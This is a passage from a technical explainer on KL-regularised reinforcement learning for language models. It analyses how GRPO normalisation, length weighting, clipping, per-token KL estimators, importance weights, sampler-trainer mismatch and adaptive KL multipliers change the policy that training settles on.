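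Both accounts fit the calculation above. On a single prompt with 0-or-1 rewards, the division only rescales the reward gradient, so an exact KL penalty still leads to a tilt. But the division enlarges the reward gradient without changing the KL term, so the policy stops at a different tilt. The size of the shift depends on the success rate, so no single β corrects it on every prompt.

The division also gives extra weight to prompts that the policy almost always or almost never solves, which changes the trade-off between prompts that share parameters. *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mroueh, Dupuis and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on how much a GRPO update improves expected reward. The bound subtracts a term proportional to (1 − σ)/σ times the distance the policy moves. That factor is 1 at a success rate of 50%, about 9 at 99%, and grows without limit as the rate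 approaches 0% or 100%. The paper notes that DAPO, a variant of GRPO, controls this factor by filtering out prompts whose sampled answers are all correct or all wrong.

### Putting the KL term inside the normalised reward

A developer can subtract β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] from the reward before GRPO normalises it. The argument here is derived from the equal-value condition, not quoted from a paper.

At the exponential tilt, the KL-shaped reward equals V for every response, so every group has a standard deviation of zero and the advantage is 0/0. GRPO's convention sets it to zero, which makes the tilt a resting point. It is the only resting point with full support. At any other full-support policy, the response with the highest KL-shaped reward has a positive expected advantage, because its reward is never below its group's mean and is sometimes above it. Since expected advantages average to zero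 under the policy, they can't all be equal, and a resting point requires them to be.

*Diffusion Alignment Beyond KL* (Ou, Si and colleagues, 2026) proves, for image generators, that the variance of r/β − log(π/π_ref) reaches its minimum of zero at the tilted distribution π* ∝ π_ref exp(r/β). It also proves that half this variance has the same gradient as KL(π‖π*) when the samples come from the current policy.

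Dividing by the standard deviation keeps the policy from settling at this point when the step size is fixed. The numerator and the denominator shrink together, so the advantages stay near 1 in size however close the policy is to the optimum. In the two-response example with very large groups, the expected update is √(π(A)π(B)) times the sign of the difference between the two values. Near the optimum, where π(A) is 0.8, this equals 0.4 on one side and −0.4 on the other. With a fixed step size of 0.1, the parameter keeps jumping back and forth across the optimum by 0.04. Decreasing the step size over the run lets it settle. Most code adds a small constant to the denominator, but this matters only once the standard deviation has fallen to a similar size.

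The division also keeps sampling noise from fading near the tilt, because tiny differences between KL-shaped rewards become advantages of ordinary size.

A related problem arises far from the optimum when every response in a group is correct. Only the KL term then varies, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels β. A penalty with β = 0.001 becomes as strong as one with β = 1, apart from the effect of the small constant added to the standard deviation. *APR* (2026) describes this effect for a penalty on response length and avoids it by training only on groups with both correct and incorrect responses. With a KL penalty, that filter would also discard the groups where the only training signal is towards the reference model.

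We can avoid this problem by subtracting the group mean without dividing by the group standard deviation. If the KL term is in the reward, the factor 1 − 1/G scales the reward and KL parts of the gradient equally, so β doesn't change.

### Dividing by response length

A token in a 1,000-token response has a tenth of the weight of a token in a 100-token response. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that this affects correct and incorrect responses differently. Short correct responses are reinforced more per token, so the policy learns to be brief, while long incorrect ones are penalised less per token, so incorrect responses grow longer. The direction of the bias therefore depends on accuracy. The paper argues that the effect in GRPO is modest because correct and incorrect samples contribute roughly equally to each step.

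Zichen Liu, Changyu Chen and colleagues identified this bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-like Training* (2025). Their variant, Dr. GRPO, does not divide by length or by the standard deviation. *Learning When to Think* (2026) reports that Liu and colleagues attribute the "length explosion" seen in reasoning models to the length term. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that Dr. GRPO lowers the bias but makes the gradient noisier.

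Length normalisation need not change the resting policy, however. GRPO divides both the reward term and the KL term by the response's length, T(y). At rest, all the weights must be equal:

[P_G(y) − β(1 − π_ref(y)/π(y))] / T(y) = c for every response y

Multiplying by T(y) and averaging over the policy's responses gives c · E[T] = 0, because the expected advantages and 1 − π_ref/π both average to zero. So c is zero, every bracket is zero, and the fixed point is the one Vojnovic and Yun found without a length term.

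That cancellation depends on k3. Suppose we replace k3 with k2, whose gradient as a loss is correct, while still subtracting the mean reward and dividing by length. The bracket becomes r(y) − E[r] − β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], which averages to −β KL(π‖π_ref) instead of zero. Solving for the resting policy gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp([r(y) + m T(y)]/β), with m = β KL(π‖π_ref)/E[T]

The policy behaves as if each token earned a bonus of m. In the original three-answer example, with β = 0.2, suppose C is four tokens long and A and B are one token each. The policy settles at probabilities of 0.243 for A, 0.379 for B and 0.378 for C, so the worthless answer C gets more than twice its probability under the tilt, 0.174. If A is the long answer instead, its probability rises from 0.323 to 0.92 and the drift rises from 1.35 to 4.03 nats.

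This bonus disappears if the KL term is included in the reward before the mean is subtracted, because every bracket is then zero at the tilt. Zhang proves a similar result for a regression loss, where positive length weights do not change the target policy if the baseline is fitted with the same weights.

These results assume a separate probability for every response. When prompts share parameters, or when there is no KL penalty to create an interior stationary point, length weights affect the outcome through the direction of each update. Schwab shows that the expected update can lower the success rate only if lengths vary among responses with the same reward; a difference in average length between successes and failures is not enough. He checked a grid of 1,176 policies over three responses, with a failure and a success that each take L steps and another success that takes one step. The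 update lowered the success rate for none of the policies for L up to 10, for 3 at L = 20, and for 156 at L = 100.

Fei Ding and colleagues proved in July 2026, in *On the Impossibility of Unbiased and Length-Invariant Policy Optimization with Outcome Rewards*, that no length weighting is both unbiased and length-invariant. The score function is a sum with one term per token, and the exact gradient weights these terms equally, so longer responses get more total weight. Giving every response the same total weight requires dividing by length, which changes the average. Schwab adds that a biased direction may still increase the reward.

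### Clipping

PPO and GRPO often take several steps on one batch. They multiply each advantage by the ratio ρ = π(y)/π_old(y), where π_old is the policy that generated the batch, and maximise

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − κ, 1 + κ) A)

κ is a small number such as 0.2, and clip keeps ρ between 1 − κ and 1 + κ. A response with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once ρ exceeds 1 + κ, and one with a negative advantage stops once ρ falls below 1 − κ. *ProAS* (2026) notes that a ratio outside the interval still has a gradient if it moved in the unfavourable direction, so the update can bring it back.

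Clipping has no effect on the first step after sampling, because the probability ratio ρ is exactly 1. At a stationary point, the old and new policies are the same, so clipping doesn't move it. Vojnovic and Yun leave clipping out of their analysis for this reason, and note that sufficiently small steps never reach the clipping limits.

With larger steps, clipping biases the later updates on a batch. It also affects rare and common responses differently. If κ is 0.2, a response with a probability of 0.01 reaches the upper limit at 0.012. A response with a probability of 0.9 can't reach it, because its ratio can't exceed 1/0.9, or about 1.11. GRPO doesn't clip the KL term, so a clipped response contributes no reward gradient, but the KL term still pulls the policy towards the reference model.

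Random rewards make this bias visible. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems and found that methods with unbiased gradients, including RLOO, preserved performance under random rewards. They attribute the unexpected changes in performance under PPO and GRPO to heuristics such as clipping and normalisation. Clipping is the more likely cause of the two, because a random reward is independent of the response, so every response's expected advantage is zero with or without division by the standard deviation.

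Clipping can't replace the KL budget ε, although it is sometimes described as a substitute for a KL constraint. Mroueh and colleagues derive clipping as a relaxation of a KL constraint, but that constraint limits the distance from the policy that generated the batch, not from the reference model. Changes can therefore compound across batches. If each batch raises a response's probability by a factor of 1.2, then 38 batches raise it about a thousandfold.

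### When group size sets the abstention rate

Normalisation can also override a penalty that a developer chose. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, study a scoring rule meant to discourage hallucination. The rule gives 1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong answer and 0 for declining to answer. Answering therefore has a higher expected score than declining only when the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is about 82% for λ = 4.5.

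Suppose declining earns 0 and the model almost always declines, so that a group of G responses contains at most one answer. If that answer earns r, its distance from the group mean is r(1 − 1/G) and the standard deviation is |r|√(G − 1)/G. Dividing the first by the second gives an advantage of √(G − 1) if the answer is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, whatever the size of the penalty. The model therefore learns to answer more often whenever its chance of being right is above one half.

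For questions the model has a 50% to 82% chance of getting right, training makes answers more common when they are rare, but rarer when a group contains many of them. Many answers in a group share one standard deviation, so a wrong answer again counts λ times as much as a correct one, and these questions have a negative expected score under the rule. Che and colleagues show that the answer rate settles at order 1/G.

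Suppose a model gets a question right 70% of the time, with λ = 4.5 and no KL penalty. Answering loses 0.65 points on average, so the best policy never answers. Enumerating the possible groups shows that GRPO instead settles at an answer rate of about 72% with groups of eight and about 6% with groups of 64.

Che and colleagues tested the prediction by training a four-parameter head on features from Qwen2.5-1.5B. When answers were rare, penalties of 1, 4 and 9 gave the same expected update. The answer rate at which the two regimes meet fell by a factor of 3.79 when the group size rose from 64 to 256, close to the predicted factor of 4. Discarding groups with identical rewards, as DAPO does, does not help, because it leaves the expected reward update per sampled response unchanged.

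The same paper describes a second failure, which normalisation does not cause. Both the reward gradient and the gradient of KL(π‖π_ref) for the decision to answer contain the factor x(1 − x), where x is the answer rate. Both gradients vanish as the model stops answering, so the KL penalty can't raise the answer rate again. Che and colleagues trained the whole 1.5-billion-parameter model with RLOO, whose reward gradient is unbiased, on a mixture in which answering every question loses points. On 500 questions that the model could usually answer, the median answer rate fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten steps. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94–97% of the time.

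This collapse happens because the questions share parameters, so learning to decline the hard ones also makes the model decline the easy ones. When Che and colleagues removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. They also prove that a policy with separate parameters for each prompt does not collapse. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed in the same way but recovered after more than 6,000 steps. The forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), would have kept the answer rate above a floor proportional to β, because its gradient does not vanish when the model stops answering.

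## What changes when responses are token sequences and samples come from an older policy?

A KL gradient that is correct when each response is a single draw from the current policy can be wrong in real training. Language models sample one token at a time, and many batches contain responses from an earlier version of the model or from software that computes slightly different probabilities.

### What per-token gradients leave out

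GRPO computes its KL term one token at a time and adds up the results. Write ℓ_t for the log-ratio of token t given the tokens before it, and g_t for that token's score, ∇log π(y_t | y₁…y_{t−1}). A response's log-ratio is the sum of its ℓ's and its score is the sum of its g's, so the exact gradient is

∇KL(π‖π_ref) = E_{y∼π}[(Σ_s ℓ_s)(Σ_t g_t)]

Multiplying out gives one product for each pair of positions. If s comes before t, ℓ_s is already fixed when the model chooses token t, and g_t averages to zero over that choice. Those products therefore vanish on average, which leaves

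∇KL(π‖π_ref) = E[Σ_t ℓ_t g_t] + E[Σ_t (ℓ_{t+1} + … + ℓ_T) g_t]

The first term is the sum of the correct per-token gradients. The second arises because token t affects the text that follows, and therefore the drift at later positions. Tang and Munos point out that a per-token loss omits the second term even if its gradient is exact at every position.

With k3 as the per-token loss, the expected gradient is that of the forward KL at each position, averaged over prefixes sampled from the policy. This is not part of a sequence-level gradient, because the forward KL for whole sequences, KL(π_ref‖π), averages over prefixes sampled from the reference model.

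A two-token example shows how much the missing term can matter. Suppose a solution can start with X or Y, and the reference model chooses each half the time. The reference model then finishes correctly 10% of the time after X and 90% after Y. A correct solution has reward 1, β is 0.2, and each prefix has its own logits.

No drift follows the second token, so both versions of the gradient lead to the same second step, with a success rate of 94.3% after X and 99.9% after Y. Reaching those rates requires a drift of 1.96 nats after X but only 0.10 after Y. Because the per-token gradient for the first token omits this difference and the later rewards are nearly equal, the policy keeps choosing X far too often.

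| KL gradient | Probability of X | Expected reward | Drift (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sequence gradient | 0.105 | 0.993 | 0.653 |
| Sum of per-token gradients | 0.430 | 0.975 | 0.909 |

The per-token version gets less reward and ends up further from the reference model. The best policy with a reward of 0.975 is only 0.58 nats away in KL divergence. In this example the per-token update isn't the gradient of any objective either, because its cross-derivatives differ as soon as the second step departs from the reference model.

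### Crediting each token with the drift that follows

Combining the two terms gives the lower-variance form of the estimator, which Tang and Munos call cumulative:

Σ_t (ℓ_t + ℓ_{t+1} + … + ℓ_T) g_t

This estimator has the same average as the product of the two full sums but leaves out almost half of the terms, which only add noise. For a response of 1,000 tokens, it omits 499,500 of the million products. The other way to reduce noise is to keep the full sums and subtract a baseline, the average log-ratio of the other responses in the batch. Tang and Munos note that the two methods are hard to combine because it is difficult to compute a useful baseline for each token position.

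Algorithms that put the log-ratio in the reward already account for later drift. RLOO multiplies the whole response's score by its total log-ratio, and PPO adds later penalties to each token's return. The omission therefore mainly affects losses like GRPO's.

Tang and Munos tested the difference by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solely to minimise its KL divergence from a 70-billion-parameter one. The correct per-token gradient reduced the divergence, while per-token k3 made little progress. The full sequence gradient worked faster than the per-token one, and both noise reductions made it faster still. The test favours methods that handle large divergences well, because the two models start far apart, whereas ordinary RLHF starts at zero divergence.

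*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* adds the missing term to GRPO. It computes each response's advantage from the reward alone, then subtracts β(ℓ_t + … + ℓ_T) from the advantage at token t. This takes one backward cumulative sum over log-ratios the trainer already has.

The order of KL subtraction and normalisation matters because GRPO's normalisation changes the reward objective. With 0-or-1 rewards, a success rate of p and very large groups, the expected reward update is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p instead of p. The slope of 2 arcsin √p, which is 1/√(p(1−p)), should multiply the reward term but not the KL term. Subtracting the KL term before normalisation rescales both terms and changes the group's mean and standard deviation. In the paper's experiments, GRPO with the KL term in the normalised reward collapsed at all three model sizes.

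The correction also makes KL drift a process-level signal, which scores intermediate steps as well as the final answer. At the exponential tilt, the value of a prefix is the final reward minus β times the sum of the log-ratios of the remaining tokens. The equal-value condition makes this value the same for every completion, so adding a token changes it by exactly β times that token's log-ratio.

In the two-token example, the value is 0.863 before the first token, 0.551 after X and 0.979 after Y. The tilt lowers the probability of X from 0.5 to 0.105, and 0.2 × log(0.105/0.5) is −0.31, which matches the fall in value from 0.863 to 0.551. So at the optimum, each token's log-ratio measures how much that token raised or lowered the value.

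The method corrects the KL gradient for sequences but keeps GRPO's normalised reward, so the success rate still changes the effective multiplier. Its results depended on the model. On the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, the 30-billion-parameter model solved 45.2% of problems in at least one of 16 attempts with this method, compared with 22.0% when the KL term was in the loss. The 4-billion-parameter model solved 42.2% with this method and 50.9% with the KL term in the loss.

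### The importance weight that the KL term needs

After the first of several steps on a batch, the responses come from an older policy, π_old. For any quantity f(y), multiplying and dividing by π_old(y) gives

E_{y∼π}[f(y)] = E_{y∼π_old}[ρ(y) f(y)], with ρ(y) = π(y)/π_old(y)

An average over the current policy π can be estimated from old samples by weighting each response y to a prompt x by ρ = π(y|x)/π_old(y|x), as long as π_old can produce every response that π can. KL drift is also an average over the current policy, so its estimate needs the weight ρ just as the reward estimate does.

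GRPO's published loss contains min(ρA, clip(ρ)A) − βk3. The ratio multiplies the advantage A but not k3. Zhang and colleagues identified this omission and replaced k3 with ρ·k3. Multiplying out the corrected term also shows why k3 is an unnormalised KL divergence:

ρ·k3 = ρ log(π/π_ref) + π_ref/π_old − ρ

Averaged over samples from the older policy, the three parts are KL(π‖π_ref), the total mass of π_ref, and the negative of the total mass of π. The last two together are the correction term in the unnormalised KL divergence.

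The correction has a use even though both totals are 1. Differentiating ρ log(π/π_ref) gives ρ[log(π/π_ref) + 1]∇log π, in which the 1 contributes only noise. The middle part, π_ref/π_old, does not depend on the parameters, and differentiating −ρ removes the 1. What remains is the exact coefficient for every sample:

∇(ρ·k3) = ρ log(π/π_ref) ∇log π

The weight ρ corrects for sampling from the older policy. Differentiating ρ also restores the score-function term that differentiating k3 alone omits. If a stop-gradient holds ρ fixed, that term is still missing.

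In the two-response example, the policy gives A probability 0.8 and the reference model gives it 0.5, but here the samples come from an older policy that gives it 0.7. The exact KL gradient is 0.222.

| Estimate in loss | Fresh samples | Old samples, no weight | Old samples, ρ held fixed | Old samples, ρ differentiated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | −0.100 | 0 | 0.222 |
| k2 | 0.222 | 0.286 | 0.222 | 0.172 |
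| k3 | 0.300 | 0.413 | 0.300 | 0.222 |

k1 in the loss has no average effect on fresh samples, but on unweighted old ones it pushes the policy away from π_old, which here also means away from the reference model. k2 needs a fixed weight, while k1 and k3 need a differentiated one. A developer who changes the estimate without changing the treatment of ρ can therefore turn a correct gradient into a biased one.

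Zhang and colleagues derive matching losses, which they call Regularized Policy Gradient, for both directions of the KL divergence. Their training framework also periodically replaces the reference model with a recent policy, which changes the optimisation problem as well as the estimator. If each of n stages reaches its optimum and the next stage uses that optimum as its reference, the final policy is proportional to π_ref exp(nr/β), where π_ref is the original reference model. This is the optimum of a single stage with a KL multiplier of β/n, so each replacement allows the policy to drift further from the original model.

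The technical report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025) uses the same weighted k3, multiplying each token's term by the ratio of its current to its old probability. The report explains that unweighted k3 is noisy because it puts very large coefficients on tokens that are much less likely under the policy than under the reference model. It adds that a weak KL penalty, or none, can work better in some domains, such as mathematics.

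DeepSeek applies the correction token by token, which fixes each per-token gradient but leaves out the token's effect on later drift. Future-KL GRPO includes that effect, but it needs an importance weight to account for samples from the older policy.

### Weights for tokens or for whole responses

For sequences, ρ(y) is the product of the token ratios ρ₁, …, ρ_T. The exact KL gradient from old samples is

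∇KL(π‖π_ref) = E_{y∼π_old}[Σ_t Σ_{s≥t} (ρ₁ ⋯ ρ_s) ℓ_s g_t]

The ratios after position s average to 1, so we can drop them from the term for the drift at s. But the terms for late tokens still contain products of hundreds or thousands of ratios, so their variance still grows exponentially, as described earlier. In the earlier example, where each ratio has a variance of 0.01, the product's variance reaches 1 after about 70 tokens. A batch of weighted samples is then about as informative as half as many unweighted ones.

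Most trainers therefore weight each token by its own ratio, ρ_t. This is much more stable, but it corrects only the choice at position t. The prefix before that token and the continuation after it still come from the old policy, as *Regularized Score Centering* (Bai, Ye et al., 2026) explains.

Suppose the old policy in the two-token example is the reference model, and the current policy has learned to finish correctly 94.3% of the time after X and 99.9% after Y. Opening with Y now has a true advantage over X of only 0.056 in expected reward. With token-level weights, the update still uses the old success rates of 10% and 90%, so it uses an advantage of 0.8 for Y.

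Capping the weights reduces the noise further but adds more bias. Another compromise is to weight each response by the geometric average of its token ratios, which stops the weight from growing with length but no longer gives the exact average.

As with clipping, none of these choices moves the fixed point when old samples are the only problem, because every ratio is 1 there. Before training reaches that point, the bias can slow it or make it unstable, and can lead a network with shared parameters to a different fixed point.

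### An arrangement that tolerates other samplers

One arrangement keeps the exponential tilt as a resting point even if the samples always come from a different policy, q, and the trainer uses no importance weights. It puts the whole response's log-ratio in the reward and subtracts the average KL-shaped reward of the other responses. With w(y) = r(y) − β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], the expected update is

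E_{y∼q}[(w(y) − w̄) ∇log π(y)], where w̄ is the average of w under q

At the tilt, w(y) is the same for every response, so every bracket is zero regardless of which policy generated the response. For a fixed q, this update reduces the variance of w. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* uses the same least-squares fit to the equal-value condition. Tang and Munos cite earlier results that a squared log-ratio is the only penalty that preserves the optimal policy when the samples come from another policy.

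The choice of baseline doesn't change the average gradient on fresh samples, but it matters when samples come from an older policy. If the trainer subtracts only the mean reward and puts k2 in the loss, the bracket at the tilt is a constant, V minus the mean reward. This constant multiplies the score, whose average under q is no longer zero, so the tilt is no longer a resting point. The cumulative form has a similar problem, because dropping earlier log-ratios is valid only if the score averages to zero at each position, which requires either fresh samples or uncapped token weights.

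### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Large training systems use one program, the inference engine, to generate responses quickly and another, the trainer, to compute gradients. The two can assign different probabilities to the same token even when they hold the same weights. One reason is that computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an example in a 4-bit number format, where (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 equals 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) equals 2. Many engines also store numbers less precisely than the trainer to save time and memory.

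Yao, Liu and colleagues observed that this gap makes training off-policy even when every response is sampled with the current weights. Unlike the gap caused by old weights, it remains when the policy stops changing.

In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) have the trainer also compute each token's probability at the sampler's older weights. This splits the log-ratio between trainer and sampler exactly into a policy lag, caused by updates since sampling, and a numerical discrepancy between the two programs. They found that the discrepancy stays roughly constant during training. The lag grows with the trainer's updates, and the bias it causes affects the next update.

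To see what a mismatch does to the reward gradient, let q be the sampler's next-token distribution after some prefix, p the trainer's, and g the score under p. The average update splits into two parts:

E_q[R g] = E_q[R] · E_q[g] + Cov_q(R, g)

Only the covariance depends on which tokens led to higher rewards. The first part is zero when q and p are equal. Otherwise E_q[g] is −∇KL(q‖p), so this part of the update pulls the trainer towards the sampler when the expected reward is positive and pushes it away when the expected reward is negative. Marek and Ryabinin call this part "drift", but "sampler pull" is less confusing because it is unrelated to KL drift from the reference model.

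After each update, the system copies the trainer's weights to the sampler, which reproduces the gap. If the sampler stayed fixed, the pull would be harmless because the trainer would eventually match it. Suppose answers A and B both earn a reward of 1, and the sampler's logit for A is always 0.1 higher than the trainer's. The trainer starts by giving A a probability of 0.5, the sampler gives it 0.525, and the first update averages 0.025. With a step size of 1, about 136 updates raise the trainer's probability of A to 0.9.

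Subtracting the group's mean reward would stop the movement in this one-token example, but it doesn't work in general because the pull arises separately at each prefix. The expected reward given a prefix is above average if the prefix contains a good start and below average if it contains a mistake.

### Score centering

Uncapped importance weights cancel the sampler pull at each prefix, but they can be very large for rare tokens. Capping them restores part of the pull. Marek and Ryabinin instead subtract the sampler's average score from g, giving g − E_q[g]. This centred score averages to zero under the sampler, so only the covariance remains. Unlike an ordinary baseline, which reduces noise, this subtraction changes the average update.

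Computing E_q[g] exactly requires the sampler's probability for every token in the vocabulary. Storing these probabilities for a batch of 1,024 responses of 32,000 tokens each would take about 20 terabytes. Marek and Ryabinin store only the 128 most likely tokens at each position and fill in the rest with the trainer's probabilities, rescaled. Their run times were within 1% of those of the other methods.

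In one experiment, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained on mathematics while the sampler's numbers were stored at progressively lower precision. With 8-bit numbers, training was stable without any correction and reached 58% accuracy on the training problems. When the sampler's cache of earlier tokens used a 4-bit floating-point format, the uncorrected run collapsed within 200 steps, while score centering reached 52% and capped importance weights reached 51%. In the harshest setting, with an 8-bit integer sampler and a 4-bit integer cache, score centering reached 30%, capped weights reached 12% and every other method finished below 5%.

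Marek and Ryabinin made the mismatch severe so that differences would appear in short runs. At milder levels, score centering and capped weights performed about equally.

Score centering is less effective when the sampler uses old model weights, because the remaining covariance is still an average over the sampler's distribution. When the sampler received new weights only every 64 steps, combining score centering with importance weights worked best. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in 40-step runs on smaller models.

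Bai and colleagues address lag by adding a KL penalty between the current policy and the policy that generated the data. They estimate this penalty from old samples, using the importance weight that GRPO's KL term lacks. The penalty keeps the current policy close to the sampling policy, but the sampling policy changes at each refresh, so the penalty does not limit drift from the original reference model.

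### Making the two programs agree

The alternative is to remove the numerical discrepancy at its source by aligning the kernels, the low-level routines for the model's arithmetic. Both programs then perform the same operations in the same order and produce identical probabilities. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* demonstrates this with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Over 100 steps, the run with aligned kernels earned more reward than the run with mismatched ones. The measured KL divergence between the two programs was exactly zero in the aligned run.

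Even a small gap between the trainer's and sampler's probabilities can destabilise training. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) relays a report from the company Fireworks about GLM-5.2. With a KL divergence of about 0.013 between trainer and sampler, clipping discarded roughly 45% of tokens and the reward collapsed at around step 20. A run with identical probabilities clipped no tokens and stayed stable.

Marek and Ryabinin argued in September 2026 that eliminating the mismatch completely was impractical because it would slow generation too much. The slowdown has since turned out to be modest on at least some large models. *Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that exact agreement reduced generation throughput by 8.7% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. *Unlocking Stable On-Policy RL on TPU with Bitwise-Zero Train–Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Chai and colleagues, November 2026) describes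 aligned kernels for Google's TPUs.

Once the kernels are aligned, only the policy lag needs correcting. REINFORCE Zero, a method from NVIDIA Research and Inferact, corrects it with an uncapped importance weight for each token. According to Shen and colleagues, these weights control the lag because it changes smoothly, whereas a numerical mismatch fluctuates and persists despite the weights. Training was stable for 20,000 updates, and the policy still learned when samples were 64 policy versions old. Running generation and training at the same time made training steps 2.40 times as fast as alternating between them with the same aligned kernels.

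REINFORCE Zero still weights each token separately, so prefixes and continuations from older policies can bias its updates while the policy is changing. It was tested on mathematical reasoning at lags of 2 and 8 and on tool use at a lag of 64. Its stability at the longest lag suggests that the remaining bias was tolerable on these tasks.

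## How is the multiplier set, and what if the measured drift is wrong?

Whether a run can meet the stationarity condition depends on the direction of its updates. The other KKT conditions require drift to stay within the budget (feasibility), β to be nonnegative, and β to be positive only if the policy uses the whole budget (complementary slackness). Whether a run meets these depends on how the training code sets β and how accurately it measures drift.

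### Dual ascent

Suppose we can find the exponential tilt for any β. Dual ascent compares the tilt's drift with the budget ε and changes β by a step size η times the difference:

β ← max(0, β + η [KL(π‖π_ref) − ε])

The update above moves β down the slope of the dual function, which is the highest value of E[r] − β [KL(π‖π_ref) − ε] over all policies. For every β ≥ 0, this value is at least the best expected reward available within the KL budget ε, and its minimum over β equals that reward. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026), which trains control policies under a KL budget, shows that the slope is ε − KL(π‖π_ref), where π is the best policy for the current β.

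Here are three steps for the three-answer example, with a budget of 1 nat, η = 0.1 and a starting β of 0.2.

| Step | β | Drift of the tilt | Drift minus budget | New β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2000 | 1.346 | 0.346 | 0.2346 |
| 2 | 0.2346 | 0.935 | −0.065 | 0.2281 |
| 3 | 0.2281 | 0.999 | −0.001 | 0.2279 |

The dual function falls from 0.505 to 0.501, which is the highest expected reward achievable with 1 nat of drift. Near the solution, drift changes by about 10 nats per unit of β, so a step size above about 0.2 would overshoot the solution and leave β further from it than before.

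A budget of 5 nats is too large to bind in this example. The first update would give β = −0.165, so the rule sets β to zero. Later updates leave it there, as complementary slackness requires.

A language model can't reach its optimum between updates of β, so practical versions update the policy and β together, using the current policy's drift.

### Controllers and fixed penalties

Ziegler and colleagues began adjusting β because runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different drifts. Their controller is

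e = clip((KL − target)/target, −0.2, 0.2), β ← β(1 + 0.1e)

Each update changes β by at most 2%, so doubling it takes at least 35 updates. Multiplication also keeps β positive. If the policy can't reach the target, β shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. The controller therefore has nearly the same equilibrium as dual ascent. *ARES* (2025), a method for training multimodal reasoning models, describes its multiplicative update as stochastic dual ascent.

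*Pixelis* (2026), a visual reasoning system, also uses the accumulated error and its latest change to set β. Its target is 0.15 nats per token, and it keeps β at or above 0.001 so that a small penalty remains even when drift is under budget.

Ziegler and colleagues used the controller for their style tasks, but fixed β at 0.1 and 0.03 for the two summarisation tasks. Fixing β is now the usual choice, and Lambert describes it as a hyperparameter that developers set for the run. With β fixed, training optimises the penalised objective without enforcing a KL budget. For a given reward, β would determine the drift at the exact optimum, but real runs may stop short of it. On a task with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues found that a significant gap from the estimated optimum remained after 2 million continuations, though longer training largely closed it.

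### Primal-dual methods for safety limits

Recent primal-dual methods for constrained RLHF update a policy and its multipliers together, but usually to enforce limits on safety scores. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) maximises helpfulness with a KL penalty whose coefficient β is fixed, subject to a minimum average score from each safety model. It adjusts a separate multiplier for each safety score.

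Standard primal-dual guarantees cover the average of all the policies in a run, but developers deploy the last one. The last policy can keep oscillating around the solution because the policy and the multipliers each update in response to the other. Li, Ju and Shroff damp this oscillation by extrapolation. Their language-model code replaces the multiplier's latest gradient g_t with 2g_t − g_{t−1}. They prove that a version with exact updates approaches the solution at a geometric rate if the policy can be any distribution. For a neural network, they prove convergence to a neighbourhood of the solution, whose size depends on the errors in each policy update.

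The small example has two answers, with rewards of 1 and 0, and a safety rule that caps the better answer's probability at its reference value of 0.3. With step sizes of 0.6, the standard method spirals away from the solution and the extrapolated one converges. Linearising the simultaneous updates near the solution shows that the standard method also converges if the multiplier's step size is below about 0.24. The experiment on a 7-billion-parameter language model also used deliberately large steps. These results support extrapolation as protection against large step sizes, but they are weaker evidence that it helps in carefully tuned runs.

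*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) avoids the interaction by using the closed-form tilt, which leaves a one-dimensional optimisation over the safety multiplier. The slope of the objective is the safety budget minus the tilted policy's expected cost. β is again fixed.

| Method | What changes β | Limit on KL drift |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed β | Nothing | None |
| Dual ascent | Drift minus budget | The budget, once β settles |
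| Ziegler and colleagues | Relative error, capped at 20% | The target, approximately |
| *Pixelis* | Per-token error and its history | A per-token average |
| Li, Ju and Shroff | Nothing | None; limits safety scores |
| *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* | Nothing | None; limits safety cost |

An adaptive β doesn't always imply a KL budget. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adjusts its KL coefficient according to the sign of the average reward, so it doesn't target a particular amount of drift.

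### A wrong gradient and a wrong reading

An adaptive run uses the gradient of the KL term to pull the policy towards the reference model, and the measured KL drift to set β. A biased gradient violates stationarity. If the measured drift is too low, the run settles where the true drift exceeds the limit, which violates feasibility. If it is too high, β stays positive while the true drift is below the limit, which violates complementary slackness.

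k2 in the loss has the correct gradient but the wrong average value, while k3 has the correct average value but the wrong gradient. The next table applies both to the three-answer example, with a budget of 1 nat and exact averages. In each row, β has settled where the measured drift equals the budget.

| KL term in loss | Drift measured with | Final β | True drift | Expected reward | Condition broken |
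|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Exact | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.501 | None |
| k2 | k2 | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.414 | Complementary slackness |
| k3 | k3 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.454 | Stationarity |

Using k2 gives the best policy for a drift limit of 0.65 nats, although the developer allowed 1 nat. The policy trained with k3 drifts by exactly the allowed amount, but it earns less reward than the best policy with that much drift.

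k2 can also read too low. In the two-response example with a budget of 0.193 nats, a controller that relies on k2 lets the better response reach a probability of 0.819. The true drift is then 0.220 nats, 14% over budget.

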